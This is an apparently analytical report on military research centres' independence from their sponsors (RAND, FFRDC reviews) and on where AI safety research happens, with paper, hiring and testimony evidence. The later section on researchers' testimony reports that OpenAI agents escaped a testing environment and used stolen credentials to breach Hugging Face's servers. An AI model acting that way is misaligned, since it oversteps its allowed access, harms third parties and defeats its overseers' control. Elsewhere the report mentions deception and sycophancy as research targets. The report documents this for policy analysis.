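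The evidence on openness and oversight is firmer, because it consists mainly of rules and legal powers. Stanford's students stopped working on secret campus projects after 1969, and its trustees stopped electing SRI's directors after 1970. The university's own decisions caused both changes. As at MIT, the campus became more open, but the people who had objected to the laboratory's work lost the chance to influence it. They had rarely managed to stop any of it, so how much this loss mattered depends on whether they would have become more effective with time.

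None of these universities tried conversion on a large scale. The closest to a civilian alternative was a new programme at Michigan, the Phoenix Project, which began in 1948 as a memorial to the dead of the two world wars. It studied peaceful uses of atomic energy, refused federal money and did no classified work. By 1955 donors had given it more than $7.4 million, mostly without conditions, and its research contributed to cancer treatment, radiocarbon dating and a Nobel Prize for the bubble chamber, a device that makes the tracks of particles visible. Rohde offers it as proof that a university could do important nuclear research without the military. Military research brought in much more money, however, with one surveillance contract bringing Willow Run $9 million in 1959 alone.

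## Research centres that depended on a single sponsor

Draper and SRI left their universities but kept their military sponsors, and Draper depended mainly on missile guidance work for the Navy and Air Force. A nonprofit that gets nearly all its money from one customer has to consider how that customer will react to what it says, even though it has no shareholders. The Pentagon relied on dozens of such centres after the Second World War, and its own officials, its outside advisers and Congress's auditors reviewed them many times.

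### RAND leaves an aircraft company

On 2 March 1946 the Army Air Forces gave the Douglas Aircraft Company a $10 million contract to study intercontinental warfare and recommend weapons and methods for it. The project was called RAND, short for research and development. Its first report, two months later, was a preliminary design for a spacecraft that could circle the Earth. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the arrangement was easier to make because a son of the Air Forces' commander, General Arnold, had married Donald Douglas's daughter.

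RAND's analysts worked for Douglas, which created a conflict of interest because the government expected all the aircraft companies to cooperate with RAND. If the analysts had recommended a type of bomber that Douglas was good at building, it would have been unclear whether they were favouring their employer. Douglas's competitors were suspicious, and Douglas thought it was losing contracts because officials wanted to look even-handed.

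Both sides therefore had reason to want RAND out of the company. The new nonprofit was incorporated on 14 May 1948, but Douglas's staff continued the work until the Air Force signed a contract with the RAND Corporation on 4 November, so November is the better date for the break. The Ford Foundation provided the initial money, and about 300 people transferred.

The break removed the conflict with manufacturers, but RAND still depended on the Air Force, whose contract remained its largest for some time. The Air Force had tried to limit its own influence by putting RAND in California, where officers in Washington could not easily interrupt the staff with daily requests.

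RAND did have some freedom. When the Air Force needed research on air defence in the late 1940s, it decided that the work RAND was willing and able to do would not meet its needs, and it joined the Army and Navy in asking MIT to set up what became Lincoln Laboratory. RAND kept its main contract and went on studying air defence in its own way. RAND's analysts also told the Air Force that its forces were vulnerable to a strategic attack, and the Air Force did more research in response. This was unwelcome news, though such news also helps a service ask for a bigger budget.

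The Air Force continued to treat profit as the main threat to good advice. In 1957 it rejected a plan to turn a large division of RAND into a profit-making company, and the division became a nonprofit instead. In 1960, after criticism from Congress, the Air Force set up the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation to take over technical direction of its missile programmes from a commercial firm.

### The Army's Operations Research Office

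In June 1948 the Army created its research centre, the General Research Office, under Johns Hopkins University. It chose Johns Hopkins partly for the intellectual independence a university was supposed to provide, but also because the university was close, had a good reputation and already ran the Applied Physics Laboratory for the Navy. Work began in September, and the centre took the name Operations Research Office in December. Its offices were at an Army post in Washington and later in a Maryland suburb, well away from the campus.

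Operations research uses data and mathematics to improve how an organisation carries out its tasks. Many of the office's researchers thought their job was to study all aspects of warfare and its long-term implications, but the Army mainly wanted help with logistics and supply, and showed little interest in research on using weapons in combat. The Office of Technology Assessment reached this last conclusion by comparing lists of the reports each centre produced, so it doesn't depend only on the researchers' complaints.

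The office and the Army got on best during the Korean War, when the researchers had the combat questions they wanted and the Army could use the answers straight away. The office sent more than 100 staff, subcontractors and consultants to Japan and Korea. They tried to inspect every destroyed enemy tank to find out what had stopped it, and they persuaded the Air Force to use its B-29 bombers at night against targets near the front.

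The quarrel over the office's mission continued after the war. By 1961 the Army wanted to get rid of the director, Ellis Johnson, but Johns Hopkins refused to dismiss him, so they agreed to end the contract. The Army dissolved the office in June 1961 and set up a nonprofit, the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC), whose contract began on 1 September. A senior member of staff joked that the initials stood for "Relax and Cooperate". The staff, research programme and leases all moved to the new corporation, and employees kept their salaries.

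The university protected Johnson even though the Army disliked him, as the Army had originally hoped a university would. But this protection lasted only as long as the Army kept paying. The new corporation had no university behind it, so a future director would have had less protection. The surviving account contains little about what the Army held against Johnson personally, and he may have been a poor manager as well as an independent one. Either way, the Army could remove him without proving its case to anyone outside.

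A similar Navy group changed host institutions several times without a dispute. MIT reluctantly took it on in 1945, although the group worked 500 miles from the campus. In 1962 it became part of the Center for Naval Analyses. The Franklin Institute, a scientific nonprofit, ran the center until the University of Rochester took over in 1967. The Navy remained the sponsor throughout, and the host institution seems to have mattered mainly as the holder of the contract.

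### Privileged access and its price

The government gradually turned these arrangements into rules, issuing a government-wide policy on FFRDCs in 1984 and later adding it to its procurement regulations. In return for privileged access to confidential data, a centre must stay objective, disclose its affairs to its sponsor and not compete with private firms. It may not bid against companies for federal contracts, and Defense Department centres do not manufacture products.

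The Aerospace Corporation's experience in the 1990s suggests that companies take these restrictions seriously. Aerospace advised the Air Force on space systems, and competing firms routinely shared confidential information with it. When Aerospace proposed to merge with SAIC, a commercial contractor, other firms that had done so objected. The Air Force considered several ways of opening up Aerospace's work and decided that breaking up the work for competition would damage Aerospace's role as a trusted adviser.

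Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of procurement, told the story in a letter printed with England's *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Federally Funded Research* (1997). Kaminski was defending the centres, but the companies had commercial reasons to object, so their reaction is fairly good evidence. AI companies have since given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, some access to internal data.

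The rules do much less to protect a centre from its sponsor. A centre can take outside work only on the sponsor's terms, and the sponsor decides at least every five years whether to renew its contract. The restrictions that make companies trust the centre also make it hard for the centre to find another customer if it offends its sponsor. The centre must make its required disclosures to the sponsor, not the public. Before the 1984 policy, officials typically decided case by case who would control outsiders' access to a study.

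Which part of the sponsor's budget funds a centre also matters. Some centres have their own line in the defence budget, but in 1995 these lines supplied less than a tenth of the centres' funding. Most of the rest came from the programmes the centres worked on. An analyst who concluded that the Pentagon should cancel a programme might therefore be cutting the centre's own income.

The sponsor also depends on the centre. In 1994 the Air Force estimated that closing Lincoln Laboratory would cost $236 million, nearly as much as the laboratory's annual Defense Department funding. A large laboratory with rare equipment is therefore fairly safe from a sudden cut, although its director may still be removed.

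### The Pentagon's 1971 review

Members of Congress had complained since 1961 that the centres grew too fast, cost too much, were not properly controlled and produced poor work. The Aerospace Corporation attracted particular attention because it was receiving $50 million a year soon after it opened. From 1968 Congress limited how much the Pentagon could spend at the centres each year. In 1970 a panel appointed to review the department's management asked the Pentagon to reconsider its relationship with each centre, noting that several universities had already cut ties with theirs.

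The *Report of the Special Study Group on Federal Contract Research Centers* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1971) was written by members of the Army, Navy, Air Force and the Defense Secretary's staff, all of which used the centres. The group heard from the sponsors and the head of each of the 12 centres, and visited the centres. It also spoke informally to three outside research organisations that did similar work, including SRI.

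The group rejected the complaint about poor quality, reasoning that the research community accepted the centres' work and that dissatisfied sponsors would have gone elsewhere. The second argument is weak when the product is independent advice. A sponsor may be satisfied because the advice is good or because it is agreeable, and someone reading a finished study can't see a conclusion that the analyst chose to omit.

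The group admitted that other organisations could now do much of the centres' work. It argued for keeping the centres because of their long experience of military problems and the time and money that a change would take. It thought the spending limit was their most serious problem. Congress had not allowed enough for inflation, and officials had to plan the work up to 18 months ahead. When a centre reached its limit, a sponsor with an urgent problem might have to give the work to a less competent organisation, even if the sponsor had the money.

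It praised the four university laboratories more strongly. They paid close to academic salaries, had grown more slowly than the government's own laboratories and tended to give up work once it stopped being research, as MIT had when it passed SAGE to MITRE.

The group also mentioned an unusually good comparison between two laboratories with a common origin. When Harvard closed its underwater sound laboratory at the end of the Second World War, some of the staff became part of a Navy laboratory in Connecticut and the rest became Penn State's Ordnance Research Laboratory. The Navy's laboratory grew consistently faster, which suggests that a university can restrain a laboratory's growth. The comparison doesn't show whether the Penn State researchers were freer to criticise the Navy.

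The group recommended removing the four university laboratories from the list of centres and keeping the other eight, with one spending limit for all of them. Congress's distrust was mostly about money, and the universities did look like better managers of it. The group was much less concerned with what the laboratories studied.

### The 1976 review and the "paid critics"

The Defense Science Board (1976), a body of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, conducted the next review. Robert Duffy, the president of Draper, chaired its task force. Draper was not one of the nine centres under review, but it depended on similar contracts. The other members were executives from Bell Laboratories and Lockheed's missile division, two retired senior officers and a Stanford physicist who monitored the study for the board. They visited all nine centres, questioned the sponsors and held public sessions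 where critics could speak.

The task force strongly endorsed the centres. Sponsors wanted more work from them than the spending limit allowed. About 25% of the centres' professional staff had doctorates, compared with 14% at the military's own laboratories, and the gap remained after the reviewers allowed for differences in the type of work. Salaries were in line with industry, and the centres' fees were about half those of commercial firms. But the reviewers could not compare the centres' support costs with the government's, so they could not say whether using the centres was cheaper than having the government do the work itself.

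The number of professional staff doing studies for the Pentagon at four advisory centres, including RAND, fell from about 975 in 1967 to 660 in 1975. The university laboratories had stayed roughly the same size.

The task force was more doubtful about independence. It found three of the advisory centres hard to tell apart from their sponsors, although it thought that some independence came through. It also asked whether an office deep inside a military command could use its control of the money to influence advice meant for the people at the top. When it discussed why the advisory centres would not grow much, it asked, "Who needs too much criticism from paid critics?" It meant that independence itself would limit demand for a centre's work.

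Their main remedy was to give the advisory centres their own budget lines, controlled at a high level, so that officials would not be paying the centres that examined their projects. They also wanted each centre to spend a fixed share of its money on research it had chosen itself. Separate budget lines would help only if the people controlling them wanted honest advice. England's later review pointed out that the sponsoring agency still decides each year how much to request for a centre with its own budget line.

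Another form of protection was to find other customers. The task force reported how many of the professional staff at five of the centres worked on projects outside the Defense Department in the mid-1970s:

| Centre | Professional staff | On non-Defense work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 480 | 220 | 46% |
| MITRE | 1,169 | 430 | 37% |
| Applied Physics Laboratory | 1,393 | 206 | 15% |
| Aerospace Corporation | 1,318 | 182 | 14% |
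| Lincoln Laboratory | 732 | 93 | 13% |

By then RAND had moved a long way from its origins as an Air Force project, and could have withstood a quarrel with the Air Force better than the Operations Research Office withstood its quarrel with the Army. Lincoln's 13% may partly reflect MIT's efforts to diversify the laboratory. The reviewers thought that outside work divided managers' attention but benefited the Pentagon overall.

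### Auditors and trustees in the 1990s

By the 1990s a large industry of commercial consultants could do much of what the centres did, and the Cold War was over. In real terms, Pentagon funding for the centres rose from almost $1.4 billion in 1985 to about $1.7 billion in 1990, and Congress then cut it to about $1.3 billion in 1995.

In a 1995 report to Congress that made no policy recommendations, the Office of Technology Assessment argued that a centre's honesty depends at least as much on its independence from its customer as on its independence from industry. It noted that a military officer might find it hard to criticise equipment his own commander had ordered. The report's advisory panel included staff from RAND, MITRE and Lincoln, who knew the system well and had an interest in it, but the office took sole responsibility for the text.

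GAO's *Defense Research and Development* (1995) asked who sat on the centres' boards. GAO, the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress. Its staff took biographies of the 141 trustees who served in the 1993 fiscal year, added information from *Who's Who* and company databases, and sent the results to the trustees to check. They found that:

- 21 trustees were retired generals or admirals;
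- 16 sat on the boards of more than one Defense Department centre;
- 13 sat on the Defense Science Board, making up 21% of its members;
- eight trustees, officers or board advisers left the centres that year for senior government jobs. One of them, William Perry, became Secretary of Defense.

GAO did not claim that its list was complete, and a list of affiliations can't show whether a trustee ever influenced a study. Overlap weakens the board as a check on the sponsor, though some is hard to avoid because few people understand both missiles and large research organisations. Anita Jones, for example, left MITRE's board in 1993 to run the Pentagon office that set policy and funding levels for all the department's centres, including MITRE's.

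A year later, GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) reported that the Pentagon had given little general guidance on protecting objectivity and had left the details to each sponsor, some of which were stricter than others. GAO also found that Aerospace and MITRE had used contract fees for entertainment and for company officers' personal expenses. The official reviews that justified keeping the centres were extensive but did not include formal surveys of the alternatives.

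In 1991 the Air Force projected that it could save $17.9 million a year by replacing some staff at the centres and other contractors with civil servants. It recruited qualified people in a small trial, and officials reported savings, but government job cuts prevented it from expanding the trial. The old argument that the civil service could not hire good engineers was evidently weaker by then. GAO's report drew mostly on earlier studies and did not try to settle the policy questions. The Defense Department generally agreed with it.

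### A critical review and the customers' reply

In 1995 a Defense Science Board task force found that commercial firms did not trust the way the Pentagon used its centres, and it recommended an independent panel to oversee the centres. The Pentagon set one up under Gordon England, a consultant. Its other members were executives from Texas Instruments and the defence contractor Loral, the head of an information technology trade association and two more consultants. None of them was among the 13 trustees GAO had found on the Defense Science Board. Any bias they had was more likely to favour commercial firms, some of which would have gained from a smaller role for the centres.

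The panel heard from every centre and its sponsors, visited several centres, and took evidence from auditors and two commercial consulting firms. Sponsors again said they were pleased with the quality of the work. The panel found that the cost of a year's technical work had fallen in real terms at almost all the centres, and several managers said that Congress's spending limits had made them focus on costs. The 1971 group had described the same limits as mostly harmful, so some of the earlier complaints may have been about inconvenience to sponsors and centres.

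But England and his colleagues concluded that much of the work no longer needed a centre with special privileges. The Defense Department's inspector general had examined 229 projects and found that sponsors had not properly justified giving 223 of them to a centre without competition. The official descriptions of each centre's essential work were so broad that they excluded very little. Any work the Army chose each year for its centre at RAND counted as essential by definition.

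The panel wanted the Pentagon to define the essential work narrowly and open the rest to competition, even if some centres became too small to survive. It also objected that one Pentagon office both sponsored two of the centres and oversaw all of them. The panel admitted it had not had time to examine every project closely.

The centres' users were furious. The Army rejected the recommendations, and senior Air Force officials said "we completely disagree with the entire premise" and suggested disbanding the panel. Kaminski, who had commissioned the review, wrote that it offered "radical solutions to problems that don't exist" and had ignored the questions he asked. He argued that the panel had misunderstood the centres' value, which came from long familiarity with their sponsors and freedom from commercial interests rather than from doing work nobody else could do.

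Kaminski had a point about competition. A firm competing for its next contract also has reasons to please the officials who award it, and unlike a centre it may have products to sell. Replacing the centres with consultants would not have made the advice more independent of the Pentagon. But his defence of the centres relied heavily on the satisfaction of senior users, as the 1971 review had, and the closeness he praised would also make it hard for a centre to give unwelcome advice.

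England's panel was supposed to be the independent check that the 1995 task force had asked for, but it could only advise. The officials it advised were the centres' customers, and they were free to reject its advice.

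## What measurements show about where AI research is done

The Pentagon's reviewers judged its research centres largely by asking the officials who used them. AI research is easier to measure from outside, because researchers publish papers, companies release models and universities record where their graduates go. Companies make nearly all the leading models, but universities still write most of the papers.

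### Models and computing power

The best-known figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. It uses the research group Epoch AI's list of notable AI models, which includes models that, for example, advanced the state of the art or attracted many citations. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, companies made 87 (91.6%), universities made one, companies and universities together made five, and other organisations made two. The companies' share for 2024 was about 90%, according to the previous edition.

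OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95 models on Epoch's list. Epoch chooses the models by hand, so it may have missed some from universities, but probably not enough to change the overall pattern. The list also includes models below the frontier, and companies' share of frontier models alone is likely to be even higher.

The share of the world's computing power that companies control is harder to measure. Stanford HAI estimates that total AI capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. It breaks this total down by chip supplier, with Nvidia accounting for over 60%, but not by who uses the chips. The computing power behind each notable model is more informative. Companies account for the highest values, although Epoch often estimates these from the hardware or the model's test results because developers don't report them.

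Building a capable model does not always take a large budget. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Stanford HAI credits careful selection of the training data. Matching Grok 4 on some tests does not make OLMo a frontier model, but an independent institute can evidently get close enough to study many of the same problems as companies.

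### Who writes the papers

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024. Where it could identify the authors' employers, 68.1% came from universities, 12.4% from government bodies, 11.5% from companies and 4.6% from nonprofits. In the United States, the companies' share was about a quarter.

Companies also seem to be producing fewer of the most influential papers. They wrote 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 and only six of those of 2024. But Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the total of six must leave out papers that companies wrote with universities. Some of the fall may therefore be a move to joint work. The figures come from OpenAlex, a public database that omits papers published only on company websites. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that it contained nothing from Anthropic.

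*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) measures joint work directly, using about 127,000 AI papers that researchers posted online between 2021 and 2025, often before peer review. A language model sorted the papers by the authors' employers. Among the 2025 papers it could sort, about 65% had only academic authors, 9% had only company authors and 26% had both. In 2021 the shares were 62%, 9% and 30%, so they changed little while the yearly number of papers more than tripled.

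The model could not sort 37% of the 2025 papers. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand and found that 31 were academic, 15 were joint and four were from companies alone. If the other unsorted papers were similar, about 36% of all the 2025 papers had at least one company author. Because the sample was small, the true share of joint papers among the unsorted ones could easily be ten points higher or lower.

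Maganur and Kejriwal also tested whether companies and universities write together as often as they would if authors teamed up at random. In a team of k authors, the chance of having at least one from each side is:

1 − aᵏ − cᵏ

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of authors are academics, 20% work for companies, and every paper has five authors. If authors teamed up at random, 67% of papers would be joint, with at least one author from each group. If only 27% were, the ratio of actual to expected joint papers would be 0.4. The real ratio was well below 1 in every large subfield examined.

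This is weak evidence of a divide between companies and universities. People mostly write with colleagues from their own team or department, so papers combining two universities would probably also be rarer than random pairing would predict. The sorting is also too coarse to answer some questions that matter for safety research. It had no category for independent institutes and treated government laboratories as academic, so a Los Alamos paper would count as university work.

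Some companies write papers with universities far more often than others. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that joint papers at leading AI conferences had grown in number and as a share of the total since about 2017. Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia was the most active company partner, followed by Alibaba. Google came seventh, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made the top ten. Nine of the ten most active academic partners were in China or Singapore. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few joint papers between leading American universities and AI companies. Academics may therefore write many papers with companies and still have little contact with the American developers of frontier models.

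### Which safety problems companies study

Strauss and colleagues also compared what companies and universities study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each paper had at least one author from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. A keyword search cut the list roughly in half. A language model then classified 1,178 of the remaining papers as being about safety or reliability and sorted them into eight topics based on their titles and abstracts.

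Many papers had authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. The totals differ somewhat between their tables, so small differences between institutions don't mean much.

Companies published fewer papers overall than the universities, but 16% of their papers dealt with safety, compared with 12% for the universities. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the six universities. The companies concentrated on aligning models with what people want and on testing them, mostly before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias, which covers problems such as models treating job applicants differently because of their race. The economic models predict that companies will do too little safety research, but the share of papers can't test that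 prediction because it doesn't show how much research would be enough.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words associated with high-risk uses and harms. The table gives the number of papers, with credit divided between institutions. The last column, calculated from these numbers, shows the number of university papers per company paper.

| Topic | Universities | Companies | University papers per company paper |
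|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

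Companies did relatively more work on accuracy than on any other topic in the table. This fits the economic argument that companies care more about faults that cost them business. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact or writes broken code, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who never bought the product. But the pattern rests on very few papers. The medical gap may also exist because companies wrote less about medicine in general. Only 26% of the medical papers counted as safety research, and many of the rest may just have used a language model for a medical task.

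Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks that appear once a product is in use. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers covered the high-risk topics, so academics largely neglected them too. Academics may have done so partly because the companies hold the records of how people use their systems and how those systems fail, while outsiders mostly have to rely on press reports and a few public collections of chats.

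Strauss and colleagues work on an AI disclosure project and want companies to open these records, so the finding supports their case. Under their proposal, academics with confirmed identities would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Both companies and researchers would have some legal protection. The proposed access resembles the privileged access that FFRDCs have to companies' data.

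### What paper counts leave out

Counting papers gives a major discovery the same weight as a minor variation on it. The usual remedy is to count citations, and the companies' generative AI papers averaged 78, compared with 22 for the universities'. Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%, even after adjusting for topic.

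But citations measure attention as well as quality. Researchers who use a popular model are likely to cite the paper that introduced it, so companies gain citations partly because they have products. Totals for a small group of papers also depend heavily on a few of them. The data left out an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters. Academics may also do basic work that companies later develop, as Strauss and colleagues acknowledge, and citation counts don't show who had the original idea.

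These counts exclude research that companies don't publish. Google DeepMind's count of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a press report that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons. Counts also fell for Microsoft and three of the six universities, which suggests that the database was missing some recent papers. Google DeepMind's drop was much larger, so both explanations may be partly right.

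Firmer evidence shows that developers withhold information about the models themselves. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four. In 2020 the two numbers were about equal. Developers released 45 of the 95 models through online services that let outsiders send requests but not examine the model's internal workings, which was the most common form of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training dataset size or training time of several of their largest models.

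The average score on an index of how much developers disclose fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the Stanford report. Stanford HAI also notes that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on tests of responsible AI, which includes fairness and safety. Still, a company can publish its safety research freely while hiding how it trained a model. Some of the missing details may also be too dangerous to release, though outsiders can't easily tell which.

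Counts of safety research also depend on where researchers look. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 3,555 papers on AI safety and ethics. All the ethics papers came from two conferences, but safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, where new safety work often appears, as it does in blog posts. *Mind the Gap!* used only the proceedings of 12 conferences, partly because preprints have not passed peer review and partly to avoid counting the same paper twice.

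Both methods are reasonable, but they treat companies differently. A safety result that Anthropic posts only on its website can appear in the first collection but not in a count of conference papers. *Whose Safety?* found that the number of safety papers at major conferences grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, but this count covers only part of the field and doesn't show whether companies or universities were responsible for the increase.

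### Where researchers work

Frazier's warning about companies attracting professors and students from universities can be partly tested with the Computing Research Association's survey of American and Canadian departments that award PhDs in computing. The survey supports the warning more strongly for students than for professors.

In 2024, 288 new AI PhDs took jobs in companies, 145 in universities and nine in government, according to Stanford HAI, which used the association's data. Companies hired 65% of these graduates. The share is 63% in Stanford HAI's chart, which also counts graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else. In 2010, companies hired 76 new AI PhDs and universities hired 72.

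The share of graduates joining companies has fallen from a peak of 77% in 2022. The number joining companies rose only from 280 to 288 between 2022 and 2024, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI says this challenges the idea of an exodus from universities. But some of these academic jobs are probably temporary research posts, and their holders may still leave for companies. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that in 2025 new PhDs took 57 of the 76 postdoctoral posts whose holders' backgrounds were known.

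Across computing as a whole, the share of new PhDs going to companies did not show a similar decline. It was 60.4% in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*.

Few professors seem to leave for companies. Of the departures that computing departments reported in 2025, 39% were retirements, 38% were moves to other universities and only 7.5% were moves to companies. Universities also hired 55 people from companies, 13% of their new hires, but few of them took tenure-track posts. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) estimates that the number of AI professors nearly doubled over the past decade.

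These figures probably understate the problem for AI safety. The survey of departures covers all of computing, and AI professors probably get more company offers than their colleagues. A professor who keeps a university post while working part-time for a company may not count as a departure. Hiring also looks difficult. When departments explained why they had failed to fill a post, 46% said candidates had turned down their offers and 21% said they hadn't found anyone suitable. The survey doesn't show how many of those candidates chose a company. A university could also lose most of the people who know how frontier models work through only a few departures.

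### The August 2026 experiment with AI researchers

Staff numbers may matter less if AI systems can do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents did alignment research on small models that anyone can download. The agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, tried to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

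The agents tried to fix models that were not frontier models and that a university could download. If outsiders can also rent agents of similar ability, they could do this kind of research without working for an AI company. Small groups might gain the most, because an agent could supply skills they can't afford to hire. In this respect the experiment weakens the argument that safety research has to be done inside a company.

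But the researchers in this case were AI systems, and companies make nearly all of the best ones. A university would depend on a developer for both its research assistants and the models it wanted to study, and the developer could raise the price, change the terms or keep its strongest agents for its own staff. Agents also need computing power, so if experienced people become less scarce and chips become the main limit, an organisation with thousands of chips can run far more agents than a university department. Automation could therefore widen the gap between companies and everyone else even while making outsiders more productive.

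The failures in the experiment were also unusually suitable for automation, because someone had already defined them and found a way to measure them. The agents could try a method, check the score and try again. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that such work is the easiest to reward and therefore the least likely to be neglected in a company. It is harder to decide which failures matter, particularly when the answer might embarrass the model's owner. That requires independent judgement more than computing power, and beating other people's ideas on ten chosen problems doesn't test that judgement.

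A method that works on a small model may fail on a frontier model, which might, for example, be better at hiding deception, so somebody has to repeat the tests on the strongest systems. Anthropic can do this with its own models at any time, but a university would need permission for anything beyond what ordinary customers can do.

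## What AI researchers say about working inside the companies

Hiring surveys count the researchers who join companies, but they don't record why people join or what they see there. In autumn 2026, several researchers publicly explained why they had left, stayed at or refused to join a company. Many of them had the same incident in mind. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

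Testimony is good evidence of particular events, such as a warning that managers ignored, and of how a decision looked to someone who was there. It can also reveal things a company would not publish. But it is poor evidence of how common a view is, because it depends on who chooses to speak. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 safety staff are seriously worried. If five of them speak out and one of the other 900 defends the company, the public hears five critics and one defender. It would hear the same if 600 were worried and fear kept 595 of them quiet.

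### Three people who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious, but he concluded that neither was acting responsibly. He said that both were racing towards AI that improves itself until it exceeds human intelligence, and that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

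Coxon worked on pretraining, which is capability research, so he can't tell us much about how either company ran its safety research. His testimony is more useful for comparing the two companies, because he moved to the one he thought safer and left within a year. His complaint was about the race between companies, which would have continued even if safety research had moved to a university.

Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) about two weeks after leaving the team, when he was about to join METR, an independent evaluator. He thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. He did not single out Anthropic, but he wrote that it had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach partly by luck.

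Benton moved because outsiders can't see what is happening. He would count it as a win if AI progress merely continued at its present pace, and he expects that engineers could build the technical means to hold it there. But he thinks companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust claims, and that politicians have little will to act. He doubts politicians will become more willing while a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He therefore wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near misses as well as accidents, and let independent assessors check their safety plans against minimum standards.

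These demands would create more work for organisations like Benton's new employer, though he evidently held the views before he took the job. They are mostly about openness and oversight. Benton argued that somebody outside the companies should be able to check their safety research, not that the research should leave the companies.

David Robinson made a different complaint about OpenAI, where he spent three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his view that the company rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee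 Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which he said are getting bigger as the systems become more capable.

Robinson criticised the approach of strengthening safeguards after each problem. Learning from mistakes works well when the mistakes are small. But if better safeguards halve the number of failures each year while the average damage per failure triples, total damage still grows by 50% a year. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may well be true, but it doesn't address Robinson's objection to the approach itself.

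Jackson Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Redundancy means having several independent safeguards, so that one can fail without causing an accident. Companies own many nuclear plants, and a regulator can shut them down. Robinson's comparison therefore supports different working habits and stronger oversight, and a company could in principle accept both without giving up its safety research.

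Complaints of this kind began well before the Hugging Face breach. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, saying the company had prioritized products over safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). That August Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there had been a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

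Kokotajlo's account is useful evidence on openness because counts of published papers do not capture the kind of pressure he described. He named a specific mechanism, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. However, he had already left when he gave this account, and he could only guess why others had resigned.

### Bengio's appeal to those still inside

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the people he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He began by admitting that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing the research he loved, and that he changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out.

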